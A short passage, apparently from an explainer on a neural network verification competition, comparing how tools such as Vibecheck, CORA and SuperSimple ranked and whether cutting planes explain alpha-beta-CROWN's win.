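| 4 | NeuralSAT | learned clauses | bound propagation, linear programming |

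Vibecheck came second, although its developers built it in two months, mostly by having an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, write the code. They don't describe adding any cuts of their own, but the tool uses Gurobi, which generates cuts internally when it solves a mixed-integer program. CORA came sixth. It repeatedly encloses the inputs that could still be unsafe, much like clipping with the output constraint.

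The ranking does not measure how much cuts contributed to α,β-CROWN's win, because the verifiers differ in many other ways and benchmark scores depend on more than strong bounds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, finished ninth, ahead of four others. It tries a quick attack and then bound propagation without branching, so the instances it can solve do not need cuts.
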